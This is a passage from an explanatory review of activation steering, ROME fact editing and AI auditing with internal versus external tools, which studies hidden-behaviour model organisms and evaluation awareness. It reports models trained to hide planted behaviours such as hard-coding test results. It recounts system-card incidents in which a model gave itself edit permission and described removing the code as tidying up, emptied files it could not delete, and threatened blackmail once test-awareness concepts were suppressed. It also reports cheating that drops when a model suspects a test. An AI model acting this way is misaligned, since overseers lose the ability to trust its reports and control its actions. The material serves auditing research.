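A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept ($C$), how relevant it was to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

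$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. Without this rule, a model could score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" in answer to every question. Generating the examples for one concept cost less than a cent, but choosing the strength required 140 answers.

Steering too strongly damages the answer. In AxBench, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction with every method. In the earlier layers, the concept also became weaker in the answers beyond a certain strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports steered answers that were still running after 4,096 tokens in 12 of 288 sets of matched answers.

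The same study found that steering that works on multiple-choice questions may not work on free text. Steering worked as intended for flattery, lowering the average score from 2.29 to 1.35 in one direction and raising it to 2.77 in the other. But steering refusal up lowered its score from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering hallucination in either direction raised its score from 1.86 to about 2.08. A developer who tested only multiple-choice answers could therefore deploy a vector to reduce hallucination and increase it instead.

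Choosing which activations to change can matter more than adjusting how strongly to change them. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) tested a method that selects individual activations and adapts the strength of the change to each input. Gemma-2-9B averaged 83.96% accuracy on reasoning and mathematics questions with this method. Selecting activations at random lowered accuracy by 4.88 points, and using the same strength factor throughout lowered it by 0.92 points.

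### Steering compared with prompting

AxBench compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept. LoRA trains a small addition to the weights. LoReFT trains a small change to the hidden state. ReFT-r1, introduced in the same paper, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to produce it. The table gives scores out of 2 at layer 20 of each model, and the average over both models and two layers in each.

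| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

Prompting performed best, even though the strength of the steering methods could be tuned for each concept and prompting had no such setting. It also improved most with model size, probably because larger models follow instructions better. The probe's result is a reason not to choose a steering direction by how well it detects a concept. Its detection AUC was 0.940, almost the best in the study, but it was the worst steering method in the table.

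The low score for autoencoder features depends partly on how the researchers chose them. The concepts came from automatic feature labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge often describe single tokens and miss more abstract meanings. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to help select and label features, and got close to LoRA's score.

Newer steering methods have done better still. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an intervention to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, varying its strength from token to token. The intervention beat prompting on AxBench at layer 20 of both models because it expressed the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting remained the best method on AxBench, but the new steering method beat it on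 tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. Prompts may be especially good at making a model mention a topic, which is most of what AxBench tests.

Yang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 23 methods and 15 measures on the same two Gemma models. They averaged eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in knowledge, mathematics, fluency and safety. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. The all-layer version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM* raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model, with average side effects of 0.11, and by 1.30 points on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.12.

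This result doesn't make prompting better for every purpose. A developer who needs a concept expressed very strongly may accept the side effects, and some steering methods did better than prompting on individual measures. The average also weights each measure equally, while a medical company might care much more about truthfulness than mathematics.

Steering was less reliable in other languages. The researchers trained each method on English examples and tested the smaller model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, the all-layer method kept 92%, and the difference of averages kept only 46%. With the difference of averages, the model still expressed the concept about as strongly, but the loss of relevance more than doubled, so a developer who checked only for the concept would have missed the problem.

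### Steering along curved paths

If a model arranges the days of the week evenly on a circle of radius 1, the straight path that ordinary steering takes from Monday to Thursday comes within 0.22 of the centre. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight paths with paths that follow such a curve:

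$$\pi_{\text{straight}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curved}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

Here, $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the average activations for the start and the target, $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their positions along the curve, and $s$ turns a position into an activation. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the curved path passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

The researchers fitted curves to Llama 3.1 8B's activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They measured how far steering moved the output probabilities from those the model produces without it. On weekdays, this distance was 0.34 for curved paths and 0.93 for straight ones. On average, it was about 2.8 times smaller for curved paths. Straight paths often made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. However, both paths end at almost the same activation, so the advantage of curved paths matters mainly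 when steering stops partway. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), for example, straight steering towards an intermediate average made the model's predicted numbers too spread out.

Evidence for ordinary traits is weaker. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that converts activations to curved coordinates, moves them there and converts them back. The paper reports tests on two models with at most 4 billion parameters and describes the method as consistently better than linear steering. On multiple-choice questions, it did better in seven of eight comparisons. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, it raised power-seeking answers by 47 points, against 16 for linear steering. On free text, it did better in three comparisons, did worse in four and tied in one. The largest shortfall was for rudeness in the Llama model, where it raised the score by 26.1,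 against 85.7 for linear steering.

Curveball also takes more computation for every token, and Raval and colleagues built each of their datasets from 8,000 to 10,000 conversations. *PersonaManifold* (2026) suggests first checking whether the curve matters by dividing the distance along it by the straight-line distance. On the circle of weekdays, this ratio is 1.38 from Monday to Thursday but only 1.03 from Monday to Tuesday, where a straight line would work almost as well. Yang and colleagues' comparison included neither Curveball nor Wurgaft and colleagues' method, so it is unclear how these two methods compare with prompting when side effects are taken into account.

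### Editing a fact with ROME

Steering works only while it is being applied, whereas an edit to the weights is permanent. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, the best-known early editing method. ROME first locates a fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs. The first run uses an unaltered prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which disrupts the answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one activation from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" rises, that activation carried information about the fact.

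Noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave to the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the hidden state in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model finishes processing its name.

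ROME then changes one feed-forward matrix, $W$, treating it as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the matrix's input at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over random preceding texts. To place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its general idea of what the Space Needle is. The update is

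$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the inputs the matrix usually receives. Among all matrices that return $v_*$ for $k_*$, this one changes the outputs for those inputs the least.

A small example shows the calculation. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (1, 3)$. The matrix currently returns $(1, 0)$ for this key, so $\Lambda = (0, 3)$, and the new matrix is

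$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the edit, the output for the key $(1, 0)$ is $(1, 3)$, and the output for $(0, 1)$ is still $(0, 1)$. For a partly similar key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, the output changes from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.6, 2.6)$. An edit can therefore affect other subjects whose keys overlap with the edited subject's key.

On a standard test with 10,000 facts, ROME changed 99.8% of the answers as intended. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found little evidence that ROME succeeds because causal tracing shows where to edit. The study traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each at several layers. If tracing identified the best place, edits should have worked better where it found a larger effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing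 success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the causal tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the failures there probably account for much of the 94.7%. This high success rate left little variation for tracing to explain, but it also means that a developer could have edited successfully without tracing. The result was similar for other editing methods, models and measures of success. Causal tracing may still correctly describe how a model recalls a fact, because each layer adds to the same running sum, and a change in one layer can therefore override information from another.

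### Side effects and long sequences of edits

Later research tested the effects of thousands of edits. *KLOD* (2026) cites evidence that editing can harm reasoning, language inference and question answering, and that models lose earlier edits as later ones accumulate. Zhang and colleagues rate the side effects of targeted weight changes as low, but that rating seems to fit single edits better than long sequences.

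A second edit to the small matrix shows how forgetting happens. The edit should change the output for the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ from $(0.6, 2.6)$ to $(0.6, 0.6)$. The same formula, with $C$ still the identity, gives $\Lambda = (0, -2)$. The resulting update also changes the output for the first key from $(1, 3)$ to $(1, 1.8)$, so the first edit is partly lost. If the developer had solved for both keys together, one matrix could have given both outputs exactly.

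*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that leading methods still worked after 10,000 edits made as one batch, but did much worse when the edits came one after another. It proposes a sequential method that gives exactly the same model as batch editing at every step. Besides forgetting, the model can also lose its general abilities. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes this loss to edits that gradually distort the most important directions of the weight matrices, and reduces the damage by filtering out the parts of each update that interfere with those directions.

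Other methods also make long sequences of edits more stable. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that several successful editors share a normalisation step, and that performance collapses without it. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers to edit for different facts, and in its examples Llama-3-8B still answered correctly after 20,000 edits. Editing therefore doesn't always break models, though many of the earlier methods do.

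An edited fact is also of limited use if the model can't reason from it. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) puts each new fact in a story and trains the model on questions that take several steps to answer. Over five successive batches of facts, the model forgot only a little, and its MMLU score didn't fall. Unlike ROME, this approach doesn't edit a precise location in the model, but the model can use the new knowledge more widely.

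### Gains in capability and efficiency

Internal methods can also improve skills that depend on more than one fact. Zhang and colleagues review work on neurons that are mainly active for one language. Researchers have switched off Chinese-specific neurons to make a model answer in English, and ablated interfering neurons to stop a model from switching to the wrong language. In one study, deactivating 0.13% of neurons destroyed a model's ability to write in several languages. Such a small group is an efficient target for improvement, but a mistake in changing it could be very damaging.

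Researchers have also applied steering to reasoning. A vector for backtracking made models more likely to correct themselves. Another study found that a model with a single trained steering vector could match the reasoning performance of one fully tuned with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the model already had much of the ability and needed only a small change to use it. Steering a trait can also have unexpected effects. A vector for joy made a model less careful about privacy, and one for anger made it more toxic.

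Internal measurements improve efficiency mainly by identifying parts of the model that need less computation or memory. When a model processes a long document, it stores keys and values for every earlier token. Some methods keep the full store only for "retrieval heads", which look up distant information, and a shorter one for the other heads. If a quarter of the heads kept 100,000 tokens and the others kept 1,000, the store would shrink to about 26% of its size. Other methods skip layers that barely change the hidden state, or store the weights of less sensitive layers with fewer bits.

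Fine-tuning can take less compute in a similar way. Several studies in the survey updated less than 1% of a model's weights, chosen by internal measurements, and still substantially improved its performance in particular languages. These savings depend on choosing the right parts. Removing a few especially important experts from mixture-of-experts models caused a catastrophic loss of performance. Locating parts precisely also takes a great deal of compute in models with more than 100 billion parameters, which can offset some of the savings.

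### When an internal method is worth its cost

Users with only a text interface have to rely on prompts and retrieval. A developer with full access should usually try these first too, because anyone can read an instruction and change it in seconds. In Yang and colleagues' tests, no steering method had a better overall balance of effect and side effects than prompting.

Prompts do add to the cost of running a model. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), steering prompts averaged 93 tokens, which would add 93 million tokens over a million requests, although a provider can reduce this cost by storing the processed prompt. A steering vector adds no tokens and very little computation. It can therefore save more than it costs to develop if a product needs one fixed trait in every answer, provided the developer has tested its side effects on free text and in each language the product supports.

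Steering is also worth trying where instructions work poorly or a developer needs to adjust a trait gradually. In *Steer Like the LLM*, adding steering to a prompt consistently improved instruction-following, though some models became less coherent. Editing suits a few lasting corrections in a model that has to work without a document store. For prices, staff lists and other facts that change often, replacing a document is easier and doesn't change the model. Prompts can't replace internal measurements for deciding which layers to skip or compress. For these decisions, the developer can directly compare the computing used in the search with the computing it saves.

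## Whether internal access tells more than external access

Auditors usually look for faults in a model without knowing which ones it has. An auditor limited to text can ask only so many questions, so external tests can reveal failures but can't establish that there are none. Casper and colleagues argue that such tests alone are therefore not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who understood the model's computation could predict its behaviour on inputs nobody had tried.

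They illustrate this with a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. In an external test, the auditor would compare the answers given to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. In an internal test, the auditor would train classifiers to identify the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier could, the model would have no way to tailor its answers. That would be stronger evidence against tailoring than any number of matching answers, but auditors will seldom get it. A chatbot that can recall what a user said about politics must represent it somewhere, so a good classifier will usually find it, and finding it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

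Other parts of their case for internal access don't depend on interpretability tools working. An auditor can use gradients to search efficiently for prompts that make a model fail. Gradient searches on open models produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed. An auditor can also fine-tune a model to check whether a few examples bring back harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

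*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats external access as the minimum for an audit. It credits external tests with working on any architecture and giving results that are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee fails if a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it.

Both papers date from 2024 and argue about what each kind of access makes possible. Experiments from 2026 measure how much an auditor gains.

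### A baseline that is too weak

An internal tool can look useful only because researchers compared it with poor external questioning. Suppose a model recommends only cars with leather seats. One auditor discovers this with a sparse autoencoder, while another reads ten of the model's answers and misses it. If the model would have explained its rule when asked, the first auditor didn't need the autoencoder. *Pando* calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

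The paper also proves a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the questions and answers the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the output of the internal tool, and $Y$ the model's yes-or-no answer to a new input $X$. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor of $Y$ with the given evidence, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

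$I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has everything else. Its unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy rises by at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, or 10 percentage points. A gain of 5 points requires at least 0.005 nats.

The proof first shows that accuracy can't rise by more than the average change the tool's output makes to the best estimate of the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits that change to at most the square root of half the information the output provides.

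The bound is informative only for tools that add little information. An evenly balanced yes-or-no answer carries 0.69 nats. If a tool supplied all of it, the bound would be 59 points, but an auditor who starts by guessing can gain at most 50. The bound also assumes that the auditor uses the evidence as well as possible. A real auditor may benefit from a tool that adds no information, because it may make clear something the auditor had failed to work out from the model's answers.

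### Ten answers from a model with a planted rule

To control for the confounder, Pando fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to answer yes or no by following hidden rules. Each rule was a decision tree that used between one and four of the input's ten labelled fields. One scenario concerned cars, with fields including brand, colour, price and type of interior. The other two concerned choosing a film and judging whether a request violated a policy.

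Some models learned to give their true rule as a reason, some to give no reason, and some to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields. There were 720 models, 20 for each combination of scenario, rule size and type of explanation.

An AI auditor was given a model's answers to ten random inputs and the output of at most one tool. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from this evidence, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that the auditor predicted correctly. To get the model's explanation, the researchers started its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue. The last row shows the result for an ordinary program that was given the rule's form, a decision tree, and took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten answers.

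| Evidence besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, with a search over decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

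When the explanations were true, asking for them worked better than any internal tool. When they were absent or false, the two gradient-based methods (relevance patching and plain gradients) added about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, autoencoder features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

The last row makes even the gradient result less impressive. The decision-tree program had no internal access, yet it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching when explanations were false and within about 3 points otherwise. GPT-5.1 evidently missed some of the information in the ten answers, so part of the tools' advantage came from its poor use of the external evidence. The program isn't a realistic alternative for auditing an ordinary model, because the auditor wouldn't know what form the model's rules take.

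Gradients helped more with identifying the relevant fields than with predicting answers. When models gave no explanation, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%. For rules with four fields, it raised this score by 22.7 points but raised accuracy by less than 4 points. An auditor may learn that price matters without learning that the model rejects cars above \$50,000. Internal access also helped more when external evidence was scarce. With three answers instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points when explanations were absent or false.

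The researchers explain the difference between tools by what their scores measure. In the car scenario, they analysed what accounted for the variation in each tool's scores for the five fields with two possible values, such as brand and colour. Whether the rule used a field accounted for 56% of the variation for relevance patching, 19% for plain gradients and only 2% for the logit lens. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation came from differences between the fields themselves. The logit lens therefore mostly reflected how the model represents a word like "brand", which is much the same whatever the rule. Gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to the brand, which depends on the rule.

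This account of the results is convincing, but the task suits gradients unusually well, because the rules are conditions on labelled words in the input and gradient attribution scores input words. The autoencoders came from an existing collection for Gemma 2, so their features were learned before the rules were planted. Pando doesn't test whether features would be more useful for faults such as a hidden goal, which might not correspond to any particular input word.

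The researchers also had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, try to build a better auditor. It tested 78 versions in about 25 hours, at a cost of around \$600. It tried and discarded autoencoder features, attention weights and hidden states, and its best version improved on relevance patching by one or two points.

### Auditors that can choose their questions

Pando's auditor had to work with ten random inputs, whereas a real auditor can choose what to ask and follow up on the answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) let an AI investigator do both. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other users normally. Others expressed scepticism about AI regulation, favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheated on impossible programming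 problems by writing the expected test results into their code.

The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways, using example conversations or 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model showed that behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of good concealment alone or with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalised confessions. The models trained with KTO were harder to audit.

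The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools were external. They had the model continue raw text without the usual chat format, write the user's side of a conversation, or continue a reply whose opening words the investigator had supplied. Even with the same level of access, results depended heavily on how well the tools were used. They gave no improvement when the investigator had to write the inputs itself (34.5–35.0% success). When a second language model wrote a varied set of inputs, success rose to 58.0% for raw text, 53.2% for user messages and 51.6% for supplied openings.

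The five internal tools helped mainly with the easiest models, those trained on documents without KTO, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations without KTO, the success rate stayed at about 34%, and on models trained with KTO, the internal tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Steering the model towards honesty had the lowest success rate, at 22.3% overall.

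The comparison does not rule out better internal tools. The logit lens, autoencoder and activation oracle all used activations from the same 50 generic prompts, while the external tools could produce new prompts from the investigator's hints, so some of the external tools' advantage may come from better prompts. The external tools also need more control over the text than most users have, although they need no activations. An ordinary chat service adds the chat format itself and may not let customers write the start of a reply, so an outside auditor may be unable to use these tools.

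### Finding evidence and using it

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often surfaced relevant evidence without helping the investigator reach the right conclusion. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes. One is that the investigator often neglected the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did so. Another is that tools produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had not learned, and the investigator pursued those confessions.

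The last cause is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. In the model that cheated on programming problems, autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check whether the model was hard-coding the expected results. Developers who test a tool by checking whether its output relates to a behaviour they already know will therefore overestimate how much it helps an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour. The same problem arose with external evidence, when summaries of test conversations plainly described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

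Internal evidence could help when the investigator did make the connection. In one model trained on documents, the investigator uncovered the scepticism about regulation in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs when autoencoder features about AI governance guided its questions and in 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two external tools. No internal tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. Having that model write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

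Pando argues that AuditBench can't isolate what internal access adds, because it doesn't limit external questions or control what the model will explain. This is true, but AuditBench addresses the more practical question of which tool finds the most faults for an auditor with a fixed budget, even if several tools could have found the same ones.

### How the training of test models changes the result

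Both benchmarks use model organisms, so their results apply to real models only if planted behaviours leave traces similar to those of behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They taught small models (about a billion parameters) one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

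The researchers trained each quirk into OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models using seven methods. Six added training to a finished model. The seventh, which was more realistic, repeated OLMo's original DPO stage with some of the data altered to favour the quirk. The researchers adjusted the training so that different versions showed a quirk about equally often, with most within 6 percentage points of the realistic version. AuditBench didn't control for this frequency, so its easier models may have been easier only because they showed their behaviours more often.

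Internal tools varied widely in their success, even when behaviour was matched. The realistic version was usually among the hardest to interpret, but the ranking of the other methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Mixing in unrelated training data, which many researchers had expected to hide a quirk, substantially lowered activation oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Repeating the cake experiment with the training data in a different order changed little, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the pattern.

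The researchers then trained 96 more models to imitate the first group's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the imitators. For imitators of models trained with DPO, the figure was 5.6%. The imitators learned from answers in a model's normal style, whereas the usual training data may be unnatural enough to leave traces that tools easily detect. If so, tests on ordinary model organisms overstate what internal tools can find in real models.

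External tools may have the same problem. AuditBench's best tool, which continues raw text, succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing their behaviour. These models could reproduce such descriptions. A model whose fault developed during reinforcement learning would have none to reproduce.

Szablewski and colleagues provide one case where internal tools found what simple external reading missed. An AI investigator that read most of the models' answers to unrelated prompts learned almost nothing about the quirks, while activation oracles and steering sometimes revealed them. But this investigator couldn't choose the questions, and a question about restaurants might have exposed the preference for Italian food. The internal tools also generally needed a copy of the model from before it learned the quirk, for comparing activations. Developers often have such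 a copy, though outside auditors may not.

### Awareness of wrongdoing and of tests

For released models, the most detailed published evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, which report test results for each new model. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes several incidents from the Claude Mythos Preview card, published in April 2026. The incidents seem to have occurred only in earlier versions of the model. In one, the model inserted code into a file to give itself permission for an edit it wasn't supposed to make, then removed the code and described the removal as tidying up.

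A reader of the log could see that the model had removed the code but couldn't easily tell whether it meant to hide something. Inside the model, features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. An "activation verbalizer", a model trained to describe activations in words, labelled the step "cleanup to avoid detection". In another case, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them while a feature for guilt and shame was active.

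The text didn't contain this information about intent, but the information needs corroboration. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card, reports that the verbalizer can produce false statements and that Anthropic relies on concepts that appear consistently in its output across many tokens. Consistency helps against random errors, but the verbalizer may still have inferred guilt from the suspicious action itself. The summary also reports causal evidence that steering with positive emotions made destructive actions more common and steering with negative emotions made them rarer.

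Later models gave similar results. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal analysis indicated it was aware that it was breaking rules.

Internal evidence matters most for test awareness, because a model that recognises a test can distort every external result. The reasoning text reveals some of this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that remarks about being tested were about 30% more common than in Claude Opus 4.6, though Anthropic attributes this mainly to more refusals and a change in how they were worded. The card also reports that in about 29% of the main behavioural tests, the model showed internal signs of awareness that its reasoning text didn't mention, so an auditor who read only the text would have counted too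 few cases.

For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings connected awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored that high, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The share was 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The 29% for Mythos Preview isn't comparable, because that measure didn't require a connection to a choice.

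As cheema points out, the score measures how often awareness influenced a choice, but not in which direction or by how much. The model might have refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, or it might have taken a risky action because it thought nothing real was at stake.

### Measuring the effect on behaviour

Researchers can measure part of this effect externally. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark that measures behaviour cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, so the result is directly relevant to the system card. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days'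 work and from the prompt change that peralice expected to be most revealing.

A prompt can make a model more suspicious, but it can't reliably make the model believe that a test is real. With internal access, researchers can try to remove the suspicion. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности* reports an Anthropic study from July 2026 in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant. The model learned that the manager who planned to shut it down was hiding an affair. It never attempted blackmail, but concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" were active before it answered. When the researchers suppressed those concepts, the model threatened to reveal the affair in some runs.

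This is the clearest case of internal access revealing something that external tests would probably have missed. The model's good behaviour depended at least partly on representations that marked the situation as staged. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because suppressing a concept can disrupt other processing. Comparing these results with runs in which researchers suppressed unrelated concepts to a similar degree would help separate that disruption from the effect of suppressing these representations.

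### What the readings decided

The internal evidence has affected how Anthropic interprets its tests more than how it rates overall risk. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It based this on behavioural evidence, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had acted in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2, although the test-awareness score had risen by 8 points. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

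Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware they are being tested more often than the company believes. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that this would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment and that its measures of awareness are imperfect.

If the readings miss cases where the model recognises a test, an audit could greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, and the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognised the test in 43% of transcripts, based on the readings, it misbehaved in about 3.5% of the others. But if the readings caught only half the cases, it recognised the test in 86% of transcripts and misbehaved in about 14% of the others. The 14% rate would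 then be a better guide to its behaviour in real use.
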